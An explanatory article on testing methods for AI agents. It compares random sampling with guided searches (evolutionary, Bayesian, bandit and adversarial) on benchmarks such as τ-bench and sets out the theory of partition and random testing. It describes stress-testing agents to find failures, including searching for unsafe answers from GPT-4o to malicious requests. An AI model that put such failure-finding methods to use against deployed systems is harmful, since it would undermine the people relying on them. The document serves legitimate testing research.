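# Whether guided search beats random sampling for finding agent failures

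## Random sampling, guided search and what counts as a found failure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, reading a request, calling software tools and using the results to choose its next action. Developers look for an agent's weak points by running it repeatedly in a simulated environment and changing something in that environment between runs. There are too many possible changes to try them all, so testers need a way to choose. Random sampling draws each test from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results. Guided search chooses the next test using earlier results or a prediction of where failures lie. Guided search finds more failures in many published comparisons, as one would expect. How many more depends partly on the agent and partly on what the tester counts as a found failure.

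### An airline-booking agent

*τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra, includes an agent that handles airline bookings. The agent must follow a written policy and has 13 tools, six of which can change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

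A tester can vary the task, the database contents, the tools' behaviour and the simulated customer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tool calls fail, renamed the fields in tool responses and rewrote requests with the typos and abbreviations of real users. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, uses an extension called τ-trait, in which the simulated customers have different personas. A configuration is one complete setting of all these things, such as a particular customer with a particular reservation on file, a request in a particular tone and a timeout on the third tool call. The search space is the set of all configurations that the tester allows.

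Search spaces get large quickly. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 features to describe requests to a car navigation assistant, such as the type of venue, its rating and the speaker's politeness. These features combine in 11,664,000 ways, and a typical two-hour test campaign in the study tried about 900.

The oracle is the rule, program or model that decides whether a run failed. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with the single state that the policy and the customer's wishes permit, and they check that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. This check is fast and objective, but it errs in both directions. An agent that makes the correct change without first asking the customer to confirm still passes, even though it broke the policy. An agent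 that did everything right fails if the answer key is wrong, as it often was. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found flawed answers or ambiguous specifications in the other 24. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of airline runs and concluded that such errors had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents pass a task five times out of five. Wrong answer keys harm guided search more than random sampling, because a task with a wrong key fails run after run and so looks like the most promising place to search.

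A guided search usually also needs a fitness score, a number to optimize that should measure how close the agent is to failing. The airline oracle returns only pass or fail, so it cannot distinguish a near miss from an easy success. Sorokin and colleagues had the same problem with a language model that judged answers safe or unsafe. They changed its prompt so that it returned a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), which the search then tried to lower. For the airline agent, a tester might count the policy checks that the agent skipped. This count would be a useful guide only if an agent that skips a check is closer to making a wrong booking than one that skips none, which would need to be tested.

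The budget is the number of runs, tokens, dollars or hours the campaign may use. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, lists the cost of one pass over the 50 airline tasks as $10.73 with DeepSeek V3 and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, or about 21 cents and $3.61 a run.

### How guided searches choose the next test

Evolutionary search keeps a population of configurations and breeds new ones from those with the best fitness scores. In STELLAR, the basic method of Sorokin and colleagues, the population has 20 members, initially random combinations of features. The program runs and scores them, then selects parents by tournament, comparing a few members at a time and choosing the best. Crossover swaps features between two parents, so an Italian restaurant and a German bar might yield an Italian bar. Mutation occasionally changes a feature at random. The program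 runs the offspring, keeps the better configurations and starts another round.

When each run takes a lot of time or computation, a tester can fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the fitness scores of untested configurations. Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It runs the configuration that best combines a promising predicted score with high uncertainty, refits the surrogate and repeats. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists several testing methods for driving systems that work this way.

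Reinforcement learning can train a second program, an adversary, to make the agent fail by rewarding it when the agent fails or comes close to failing. The adversary can act in the middle of a run. For example, after the airline agent looks up a reservation, the adversary can decide whether the next tool call times out or what the customer says next. Training the adversary also takes runs, often a great many, and these should count toward the budget.

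Bandit allocation chooses which configurations to run or rerun from a fixed list, and it cannot add new ones. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applies it to 70 τ-bench airline scenarios using Thompson sampling. The program keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. It begins with Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, and adds one to the first number after a failure and to the second after a pass. Two failures in three runs give Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. To choose the next run, the program draws one value from each distribution, multiplies it by an impact score from 1 (read-only request) to 5 (irreversible action) and takes the highest product. A scenario with few runs has a wide distribution, so its drawn value is sometimes high enough for it to be run again. A second version adds a regression on features such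 as whether the task includes a payment, to make predictions even for scenarios that have never run.

Coverage guidance comes from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches a new part for further mutation. It doesn't need to measure how close an input is to causing a failure. Most of an agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that code coverage does not carry over to agents. A tester would have to cover something else, such as sequences of tool calls. An existing tool, ASTRAL, uses a matrix to track which combinations of input features it has covered, but it doesn't learn from failures. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each produce more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days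 to test at five seconds each.

A tester can also show a language model the transcripts of earlier runs and ask it for a configuration that is likely to fail. The model can then use information that no fitness score contains, such as the agent's stated reason for a wrong refund. Many test tools use a language model for a smaller job. In STELLAR, for example, the evolutionary algorithm picks the features, and the language model only turns them into a sentence.

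### What "random" leaves open

Random sampling is a common baseline, the simpler method against which a paper compares its new one. A paper may also include an ablation, which is the new method with one component removed, to show what that component contributes. For example, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set the weight of their regression to zero, which leaves plain Thompson sampling. Ablations are fairly easy to describe exactly, but random sampling is harder because somebody has to choose a distribution, a set of constraints and a generator.

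Rabanser and colleagues simulate tool errors by injecting a fault into each tool call with probability 20%. They then draw the fault's type, with 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits, and so on down to 2% empty responses. In their published pseudocode, the call then gets three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain. About 2% of calls therefore return an error to the agent, and a conversation with ten calls has a 19% chance of containing at least one. Without the recovery step, the chance would be 89%. Most models in the study scored near the maximum on robustness to faults, which may be partly because so few errors reached them.

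The unit that a fault probability applies to also matters. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that applies the probability to each eligible tool step, so longer tasks have more faults. At 10% per step, the chance of at least one fault is 27% for a task with three eligible steps and 72% for a task with twelve. A tester who samples tasks uniformly therefore still tests long tasks much harder than short ones.

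Constraints rule out configurations that make no sense. For example, Sorokin and colleagues drop the type of food from a request for a car repair shop. The airline case needs stricter constraints, because the oracle works only if exactly one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues ran each draft task and reworded the customer's instruction until they could see no ambiguity. If a program paired customers, reservations and requests at random without similar checks, many of the "failures" it found would be faults in the test rather than in the agent.

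The generator turns an abstract configuration into something the agent can read, and its own tendencies affect the resulting tests. For the navigation assistant, two experts judged an average of 93.5% of 50 generated requests valid. A comparison is fair only if guided search and random sampling use the same generator, constraints and set of allowed values. Otherwise, an advantage credited to the search may have come from better-written tests.

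### The chance of finding at least one failure

The failure rate, written θ, is the probability that a run on a randomly drawn configuration fails. It belongs to the agent and the sampling distribution together: a tester who doubles the rate of timeouts will probably get a different θ from the same agent. One run passes with probability 1 − θ. If the tester draws every configuration independently, n runs all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, so

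P(at least one failure in n runs) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If the agent's failure rate θ is 2%, 50 random runs have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one failure. A 95% chance takes 149 runs. If θ is 0.01%, or one failure in ten thousand runs, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. When θ is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/θ runs.

At the leaderboard's prices, 149 runs of the airline agent cost between $32 and $538, which hardly justifies building a guided search. Thirty thousand runs cost between about $6,400 and $108,000. The formula doesn't include the size of the search space, so random sampling does equally well with a thousand configurations or a billion, provided that the same share of runs fails.

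### Five ways to keep score

The formula applies to finding one failure. Testers often have other goals, and a method that does better on one measure can do worse on another. The invented figures below compare 100 runs of a guided search that finds the basic economy request early and stays close to it with 100 runs of random sampling on the same agent.

| What the tester counts | Guided search | Random sampling |
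|---|---|---|
| Runs until the first failure | 8 | 20 |
| Failing runs | 60 | 5 |
| Distinct failing configurations | 12 | 5 |
| Failure modes | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate of the failure rate | none without a correction | 5% |

A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause or a form. In the airline case, refunding more than the customer paid would be one failure mode, and opening an account for someone who gave only a name would be another. The guided search in the table found twelve ways of asking for the same forbidden change, so it found only one failure mode.

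A similar reversal occurs in real data. Sorokin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, on its own with no tools, gives unsafe answers to malicious requests. In two hours, STELLAR found 216 failures on average and random sampling found 77. The researchers then grouped similar failures from all methods into clusters. STELLAR's failures covered 58% of the clusters, while those from random sampling covered 76%. These percentages were computed on equally large samples of failures from each method, so they measure how varied the failures are in a sample of a given size. They don't show how many clusters each method reached in total, and STELLAR may have reached more because it found nearly three times as many failures.

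Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count failing runs, weighted by impact, so a payment scenario that fails ten times adds to the score ten times. Of their 70 scenarios, 24 never failed in any recorded run, so no method could have found more than 46 distinct failing scenarios, whatever its score. They acknowledge that a method that finds more failures may not find more varied ones.

Estimating the failure rate calls for a different plan. Under random sampling, the share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of θ, but it is imprecise when failures are rare. At θ = 2%, 149 runs give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a budget that nearly guarantees at least one failure still gives a poor estimate of the rate. The 60% in the invented guided search does not estimate θ, because that search targeted likely failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury make a similar point about their own method,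 saying that it can be better to measure average accuracy by spreading the budget over more scenarios with fewer runs of each.

What to count depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who only wants to know whether last night's change broke something needs one failure, quickly. Someone listing repairs needs failure modes, and a manager deciding on a release needs the failure rate. Zhong and colleagues sort driving-system testers by whether they look for a first failure, more failures, severe failures or a rate. A discovery curve plots the number of failures or failure modes found against the testing budget used, and the curves of two methods can cross.

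### The same configuration can pass and fail

So far we have treated a configuration as either failing or not. With agents this is usually less clear, because the same configuration can fail on one run and pass on another. In τ-bench the task and the database stay the same across runs, but the agent and the simulated customer both sample their words, so conversations diverge. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero wherever the model allowed it, but outcomes still varied over five runs of the same task. Possible causes include rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

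Chance therefore enters twice, once when the tester draws a configuration x and again when the agent runs on it. If p(x) is the probability that a run on x fails, then θ is the average of p(x) over the sampling distribution. Very different agents can have the same θ. With θ = 2%, one agent might fail every time on 2% of configurations and never on the rest, while another might fail 2% of the time on every configuration. Fresh random draws find a first failure equally fast in both. Guided search can be much faster than random sampling on the first agent, but it can't help on the second because every configuration is equally likely to produce a failure.

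Whether a real agent fails seems to depend partly on the task and partly on chance. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o passed about 61% of runs. If every task had that same chance of success, the agent would pass eight runs in a row on about 2% of the tasks (0.61^8). Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. The agent must therefore be much more likely to fail on some tasks than on others, and a search could find those tasks, but results on a given task also vary a lot between runs.

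Distinct failing configurations are harder to count when a configuration fails only some of the time. Suppose a configuration fails one time in twenty, and the tester sees one failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it again, the tester needs 59 more runs. The tester has to decide beforehand whether one failing run counts as a find or the failure must recur, and has to count the repeat runs against the budget. This rule matters more for guided search than for random sampling, because a search that keeps the worst-looking results will keep some that looked bad only by chance.

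Testers can control some of the randomness in a run. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) fixes the tool errors with a random seed, so the same errors recur in the same places on every replay. A tester can then compare two agents, or two runs of one agent, under identical faults. The seed does not fix what the agent says or, in a setup like τ-bench, what the simulated customer says, so two runs with the same seed can still end with different bookings.

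## What mathematics says about when guidance pays

Researchers have compared random and systematic testing mathematically since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary programs. These programs give the same result every time they run on the same input, so a configuration either fails or passes. This simpler case explains much about when guidance helps, though an agent's randomness makes guidance harder.

### Splitting the search space into groups

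In partition testing, the tester divides the search space into groups and runs at least one randomly chosen test from each. A tester of the airline agent might put cancellations in one group and all other requests in another. Whether this beats drawing at random from the whole space depends on where the failures are.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 configurations fail. Two random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99², or 2.0%. The tester instead splits the space into groups of 100 and 900 and runs one random test in each. If 8 of the failures are in the small group and 2 in the large one, the chance of finding a failure rises to 1 − (92/100 × 898/900), or 8.2%. If all 10 are in the large group, the test in the small group finds nothing and the chance drops to 10/900, or 1.1%. The split puts half the tests in a tenth of the space, so it helps only if failures are more common there.

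In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in a simulation and found hardly any difference. Most testers had expected partition testing to win easily, since it uses knowledge about the program and random testing uses almost none. One version of the simulation had 25 randomly sized groups of inputs. Each group had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, report that 32 random tests did as well in this simulation as 25 partition tests, one per group. If drawing up the groups takes any real work, running seven extra random tests is probably easier.

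Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation, varying the number of groups, the number of tests per group and the spread of failure rates. Partition testing did better each time, but random testing was always at least 80% as likely to find a failure.

Their simpler model shows why the gap stays small. All groups are the same size, each gets one test, and one group contains all the failures. Partition testing does best when that group always fails. With 1,000 groups and an overall failure rate of 0.1%, it is then certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests find one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With only 50 groups and the same failure rate, random testing is 98% as effective as partition testing.

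The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor shrank the groups with high failure rates, so that random tests seldom landed in them. Random testing was then 77% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that partition testing gains only by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. Groups whose members all behave alike helped much less than they had expected. They proposed "suspicion testing", which puts extra tests on routines that failed before, changed late in the design or were written by the least experienced programmer. For an agent, the equivalent might be a tool the developers replaced last week or a policy clause they just reworded.

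One objection to these simulations is that their failure rates are too high. Hamlet and Taylor reproduced the case from Duran and Ntafos and found an average failure rate of 4%, far above what they would expect of released software. For agents 4% may be low, since GPT-4o failed about 39% of runs on the τ-bench retail tasks. At rates like that almost any method finds a first failure within a few runs, so a comparison has to measure something harder, such as the number of failure modes each method finds.

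### The only allocation that never loses

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used algebra instead of simulation to compare partition testing with random testing. If group i has failure rate θᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 minus the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all groups. They showed that partition testing is never worse than the same number of random tests when all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended this result to groups of any size, as long as each gets tests in proportion to its size.

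The chance that all n tests pass is the nth power of the groups' mean pass rate, weighted by group size. The mean is geometric under proportional allocation and arithmetic under random sampling. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so proportional allocation is at least as likely to catch a failure. The two methods tie when every group has the same failure rate.

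The gain can be tiny, though. With ten tests on the 1,000 configurations above, proportional allocation puts one test in the small group and nine in the large one. The table compares this with random sampling and with an even split.

| Ten tests | 8 failures in the small group, 2 in the large | All 10 failures in the large group |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Proportional (1 and 9) | 9.8% | 9.6% |
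| Even split (5 and 5) | 34.8% | 5.4% |

The even split more than triples the chance of finding a failure if the tester guessed right and nearly halves it if not. Chen and Yu later proved that proportional allocation is the only one that does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are (recounted in Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001, *Proportional sampling strategy*). A tester who wants a large gain therefore has to risk a loss.

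Chen and colleagues recommend the safe version to testers who would otherwise sample at random. The tester divides the space into as many equal groups as there are tests and runs one test in each. In an experiment on published programs with planted errors, this improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best. When the tests can't be divided in exact proportion to the groups' sizes, Chen and colleagues suggest running one test in every group, then giving each further test to the group with the fewest tests for its size.

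They also say that proportional allocation is safe for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are but not necessarily the best choice for one who knows something, contrary to a common reading of their result. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) goes further in defence of partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because partition testing can be much better than random testing when the tester has good information, and the early simulations mostly gave the tester very little.

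### How much a better test may cost

All these comparisons gave both methods the same number of tests. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, instead gave them the same amount of time and calculated how much longer a systematic test can take than a random one before random testing does better.

The model divides a program's inputs into k groups. The inputs in a group either all trigger the same error or all trigger none. A random test takes one unit of time and draws from the whole input space, so it may land in a group already tested. A systematic test takes c units, including the analysis needed to choose it, and always lands in a new group, picked at random from those still untested. The tester stops at confidence x, when the tested groups contain a share x of all inputs. If no test has failed by then, the program is correct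 on at least that share.

The systematic method covers 1/k of the space per test on average, so covering a fraction x takes xk tests and xkc units of time. Random testing is faster at first but slows down as more of its tests repeat groups it has already covered. With 100 equal groups and c = 2, after 80 units random testing has covered 55% of the space and the systematic method 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and the systematic method leads from then on.

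A general limit on c follows in a few steps. Take a group that contains a share p of the inputs. After n random tests it is still untested with probability (1 − p)^n, so on average it adds p(1 − p)^n to the untested share. This number is small for a large group, because a random test soon hits it, and small for a tiny group, because it contains few inputs. It is largest when p is near 1/n, and even there it stays below 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. All k groups together therefore leave at most k/(en) untested. That falls to 1 − x by the time n reaches k/(e(1 − x)), at the latest. The systematic method takes xkc units, so random testing gets there first on average whenever

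c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)).

Böhme and Paul reach the same bound by a longer proof and state it for confidence levels above about 63%. The number of groups cancels out, so the bound holds for programs of any size. At 90% confidence it is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.09. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds. At 99% confidence the bound is about 37.

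A systematic method that stays under the bound can still lose to random sampling. When all groups are equally large, the two methods break even at about −ln(1 − x)/x, which is 2.6 at 90% confidence and 4.65 at 99%. When Böhme and Paul simulated groups of very unequal sizes, the break-even point at 99% confidence never exceeded 7. It reaches the bound of 37 only when one group fills more than 97% of the space and a great many equally tiny groups share the rest.

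They derive a second bound for a tester who wants to find as many errors as possible within a fixed time. If B is the number of random tests that fit into the budget and q is the share of inputs in the smallest failing group, the systematic method can keep up only if

c ≤ (B/k) / (1 − (1 − q)^B).

With 1,000 equal groups, the limit is 1.05 for a budget of 100 random tests, 2 for 1,600 and 5 for 5,000. A short random campaign rarely tests the same group twice, so avoiding repeats gains little. The limit is much higher when failures are in tiny groups. In one simulation, a few groups held most of the inputs and hundreds of others held very few. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and systematic testing could match it even if each systematic test took up to 100 times as long as a random one.

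These bounds assume that the systematic method recognises every group perfectly and that c never changes. Real tools recognise the groups only roughly, and their later tests usually take longer to construct than their first ones. Böhme and Paul point out that both facts reduce the time a real tool can spend per test and still beat random sampling. But the bounds also assume that the systematic method chooses each group without information about which groups contain errors. They therefore measure only the value of not repeating a test, and do not limit a search that learns where failures are.

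The model also assumes that an input that fails once will fail every time. Böhme and Paul extend this to programs that depend on thread timing by treating the thread schedule as part of the input. The equivalent for an agent would be to fix every word that the agent and the simulated customer produce, but even a temperature of zero does not reliably do that.

### Starting at random and switching later

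Böhme and Paul combine random testing, which is fast at first, with the systematic method, which is steady. Their hybrid starts with random tests and records how long each new group takes to find. It fits an exponential curve to those times to predict the wait for the next new group, and switches to systematic testing when that wait exceeds c, the time one systematic test takes.

Once testing has found j of k equal groups, a random test lands in a new one with probability 1 − j/k, so the next discovery takes 1/(1 − j/k) tests on average. The hybrid switches when this average exceeds c, which happens once j is larger than k(1 − 1/c). At c = 2 it switches after finding half the groups, and at c = 5 after finding 80% of them.

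At any moment, the hybrid has found on average at least as many groups as either method alone, provided that c is known and switching takes no time. In the simulations, it beat both methods for three of the four distributions of group sizes. For the most unequal distribution, it roughly matched the better method but was slightly behind for a while.

An agent tester could use this idea by starting with random configurations and switching to guided search when they rarely reveal new failure modes. The tester would need to recognise new failure modes during the campaign, which is harder than detecting that a program has taken a new path. The random runs also provide an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and can serve as starting data for the guided search.

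### What choosing a test costs for an agent

For an agent, c is 1 + s/r, where r is the time or money spent on a run and s is the time or money spent choosing its configuration. In the 10-millisecond example, choosing a test could take at most 31 milliseconds. Agent runs are far more expensive. If a language model reads earlier transcripts and proposes the next configuration for 5 cents (an invented figure), c is 1.24 for the airline agent with DeepSeek V3, which costs 21 cents a run, and 1.01 with Claude Opus 4.1, which costs $3.61 a run.

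At a failure rate of θ, finding the first failure takes 1/θ random runs on average. If each guided run fails with probability g, guided search takes the equivalent of c/g random runs, so it is more efficient when g/θ is greater than c. At c = 1.24, the search has to raise the chance of failure per run by more than 24%, and at c = 1.01, by more than 1%. These are small improvements compared with those needed for software tests that run in milliseconds, where a search may have to multiply the failure rate several times to make up for the time its analysis takes.

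Building the search costs money too. If it takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, the search has to save about 550 runs at $3.61 each, or about 9,500 runs at 21 cents each, to break even. A company that tests every new version of its agent can spread this cost over many campaigns.

The answer may also change if the budget is in hours. Random tests don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough computers can run 150 of them at once. An evolutionary search with a population of 20 must finish each generation before breeding the next, so it would need eight rounds for the same number of runs. If time is the only constraint, c may be well above its value in dollars.

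### What a search needs in order to learn

Besides a low c, guided search needs a fitness score that rises as configurations get closer to failure, failures that lie near one another, and noise low enough for the search to detect the rise.

Suppose the 1,000 configurations differ only in how long a tool takes to answer, from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds in equal steps. The agent stops waiting and invents an answer when the delay exceeds 9.9 seconds, so the last ten configurations fail. Random sampling needs 100 runs on average to hit one of them. Let the fitness score be the time the agent spends waiting. A search can start in the middle and keep moving half the remaining distance towards longer delays while the score rises. It tries configurations 500, 750, 875, 938, 969, 985 and 993, and the seventh fails.

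If the oracle returns only pass or fail, the score is flat. The first six runs get the same score, so the search has no basis for going up rather than down. It can do no better than a blind sweep until it hits a failure. After that, even without a score, it can find the other nine failures in about ten more runs, because they are next to the first. A flat score is therefore a bigger problem when the tester is looking for a first failure than when some failures are already known.

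A misleading score is worse than a flat one. Suppose the score counts skipped policy checks, and most of the airline agent's skipped checks occur on harmless read-only requests. The search will collect those requests and avoid bookings, where the agent makes mistakes. Each guided run may then be less likely to fail than a random run, whose chance of failure stays at θ because random sampling doesn't use a score. This risk is practical, as a replication on driving systems, described below, involved a misleading reward.

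Even an accurate record of earlier results cannot guide a search to isolated failures. If the ten failing configurations are scattered with no pattern, finding one does not help predict whether its neighbours fail, and the search has to start again for each. An agent might fail this way if it misreads one reservation number but none of the similar ones. Whether failures are isolated also depends on how the tester describes the configurations. Two requests with almost the same meaning can be far apart when described by their wording but close together when described by features such as request type and fare class.

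### What "no free lunch" does and does not mean

Scattered failures are a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem from optimisation theory. Under this theorem, all search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 configurations fail, and every arrangement of those failures is equally likely. The first configuration a search tries fails with probability 10/1,000. If it passes, the ten failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the other 999, so the next run fails with probability 10/999, whichever configuration the search picks. The same reasoning applies to each later run, so earlier results don't help a search choose among untried configurations. Any method that doesn't repeat a configuration needs 91 runs on average to find a failure (1,001/11). Random sampling with repeats needs 100, so avoiding repeats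 reduces the average by 9%, and no method can reduce it further.

A search can therefore beat random sampling on some agents only if its assumptions fit them, and it must do worse on others. A large advantage on one agent shows that the method suits that agent. It may also suit similar agents, but this needs evidence.

Guided search may still help in practice, because the theorem's average gives the same weight to every arrangement of failures, including patternless ones in which an agent handles a request correctly for a customer called Lee but fails for one called Lopez. Real agents' failures are probably more regular. GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench, for example, were concentrated in certain tasks, and a search can use that concentration without any other information. If those tasks also resemble each other, finding one failure could help to find the next, but whether they do has to be tested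 empirically.

### Failures that do not come back

An agent can pass and fail on the same configuration, which creates a problem that models of ordinary programs leave out. Suppose each of 1,000 configurations fails 5% of the time, whatever it contains, so a search has nothing to find. A tester who runs each configuration once will still see about 50 failures, and those 50 configurations will look like the agent's weak points. If the tester runs them again, about two or three will fail.

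Suppose ten of the 1,000 configurations always fail and the other 990 fail 5% of the time. Running each once flags about 60 configurations, of which only ten (17%) are real weak points. An evolutionary search that used these 60 as parents would mostly breed from configurations no more likely to fail than average. Re-running the 60 and keeping only those that fail again removes most of the false alarms, leaving about 12 or 13 configurations, of which ten are real weak points.

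Numerical fitness scores have the same weakness. If 1,000 configurations are equally good and the score has random error, the most extreme of the 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations from the true value. The best score becomes more extreme as a search tries more configurations, even if none of them is better than the others.

A search can tolerate more noise when the differences it has to detect are larger. Distinguishing a configuration that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 50% takes about a dozen runs of each, by the usual statistical standard (5% significance and 80% power). Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430 runs of each. For the airline agent, the second comparison would cost about $180 with DeepSeek V3 and $3,100 with Claude Opus 4.1. A search that raises the failure rate in small steps may therefore spend most of its budget working out which changes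 raise it.

*CADAQUES* (Bravo-Abad, 2026), a paper on software for automated scientific experiments, measured this effect on a physics problem: finding the temperature at which a simulated magnet responds most strongly to a magnetic field. Each simulation returned a noisy estimate, and occasionally a very high value appeared far from the right temperature. Three methods each ran ten campaigns, with each campaign lasting about ten seconds and running 127 to 173 simulations. Random search missed the right temperature by a wide margin in one campaign, and a local search that searched ever closer to its best result did so in five. Bayesian optimisation did so in three, after settling on a false peak.

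Bayesian optimisation spent only 3.2% of its time choosing what to simulate, so its c was about 1.03 and the time spent on guidance was not the problem. However, the experiment ran only ten campaigns per method, and none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. Bravo-Abad also used a basic version of Bayesian optimisation that did not guard against noisy best values. A version that averaged repeated measurements might have done better.

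## Experiments on ordinary software: unit tests and fuzzing

Ordinary programs give repeatable results and often finish in milliseconds, so researchers can compare testing methods on hundreds of them and repeat each comparison dozens of times. Several of these comparisons found that a guided method had little or no advantage over random testing, and in most cases the researchers could explain why.

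### Spreading tests apart

Adaptive random testing is meant to improve on random sampling by spacing tests apart. It is based on the assumption that failing inputs lie close together. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be farther away. In a widely used version, the testing tool draws a fixed number of random candidates, say ten, and measures the distance from each one to every test it has already run. It then runs the candidate whose nearest earlier test is farthest away.

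Early studies mostly counted how many tests the method ran before the first failure, and it did well by this measure. Ciupa, Pretschner and colleagues, in *On the Predictability of Random Tests for Object-Oriented Software*, cite work in which the method needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that counting tests ignores the time spent measuring distances. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutated programs, each a copy of a program with a small deliberate error. On a short program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. When they gave both methods the same small number of tests and ignored the time, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure.

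The number of distances to compute grows with the square of the number of tests, as Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) note in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*. With ten candidates per test, a campaign of 1,000 tests requires about 5 million distances, and a campaign of a million tests requires about 5 trillion.

Arcuri and Briand also complained that the earlier evidence came from simulations or from case studies with unreasonably high failure rates. High rates hide the cost, because the campaign ends before the distances pile up. Suppose adaptive random testing really does halve the number of tests. Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average, so the adaptive method saves 1/(2θ) of them. In exchange it computes about 5 × (1/(2θ))², or 1.25/θ², distances. If a test takes time r and a distance takes time d, the saving exceeds the cost only when

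r/d > 2.5/θ.

For the method to be worthwhile, running a test must take at least 250 times as long as computing a distance if the program fails on 1% of inputs, and 2.5 million times as long if it fails on one in a million. A study of programs with a 1% failure rate can therefore make the method look practical even though it would be impractical for programs that rarely fail.

Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejected the critique because its errors were artificial. His own group tested only real software with real programmers' mistakes, and he wrote that he would keep disbelieving results from injected faults until he saw evidence in their favour. His objection is reasonable for the failure rates and for whether failing inputs cluster as they do in real programs, but it doesn't affect the number of distance calculations, which is the same for real and injected faults. *VPP-ART* (2021)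 still described the time spent selecting tests as a problem and listed several attempts to reduce it, including a version that discards some of the earlier tests.

### Genetic and random search for unit tests

A genetic algorithm uses more information than adaptive random testing, because it scores every test and builds new tests from the best ones. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2015) checked whether this extra information helps when generating unit tests for Java classes in *Random or Genetic Algorithm Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* A class is a bundle of data and the functions that act on it, and a unit test is a short sequence of calls to those functions. The goal was to cover as many branches as possible, where a branch is one outcome of a condition in the code, such as the "true" side of an if statement.

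Both methods ran inside the same tool, EvoSuite, so differences in engineering could not decide the result. The random method generated one test at a time and kept it if it reached a new branch, while the genetic algorithm evolved whole suites of tests. Both used seeding, which means they sometimes took input values from constants in the program's own code. The researchers drew 1,000 classes from 110 open-source projects, and 978 of the classes were usable. They ran each method 50 times on each class, for two minutes per run.

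On average, the genetic algorithm covered 67.84% of branches and random search covered 67.94%. The effect size was 0.51. This is the probability that a run of the genetic algorithm covers more than a run of random search, so 0.5 would mean no difference. The genetic algorithm did significantly better on 122 classes and significantly worse on 81. Average coverage was identical on 612 classes, often because they were so simple that both methods covered everything.

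The fitness score explains this. For a condition such as a == b, EvoSuite uses the distance |a − b|. If some code runs only when an input equals 1, an input of 5 has a distance of 4 and an input of 3 has a distance of 2, so 3 scores better. If the programmer instead stores the result of that comparison in a true-or-false variable and tests the variable later, every wrong input has the same distance, and the score is flat until the search happens to try 1. Comparisons between two objects also give a flat score, because the objects are either the same or not.

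Of the 11,677 conditions in the classes, only 3,649, or 31%, compared numbers in a way that could produce a slope. Shamshiri and colleagues also sorted branches by the distances that they observed during the runs:

| Branches covered | Genetic algorithm | Random search with seeding |
|---|---|---|
| With a slope | 5,156 | 4,581 |
| Flat | 3,603 | 3,979 |

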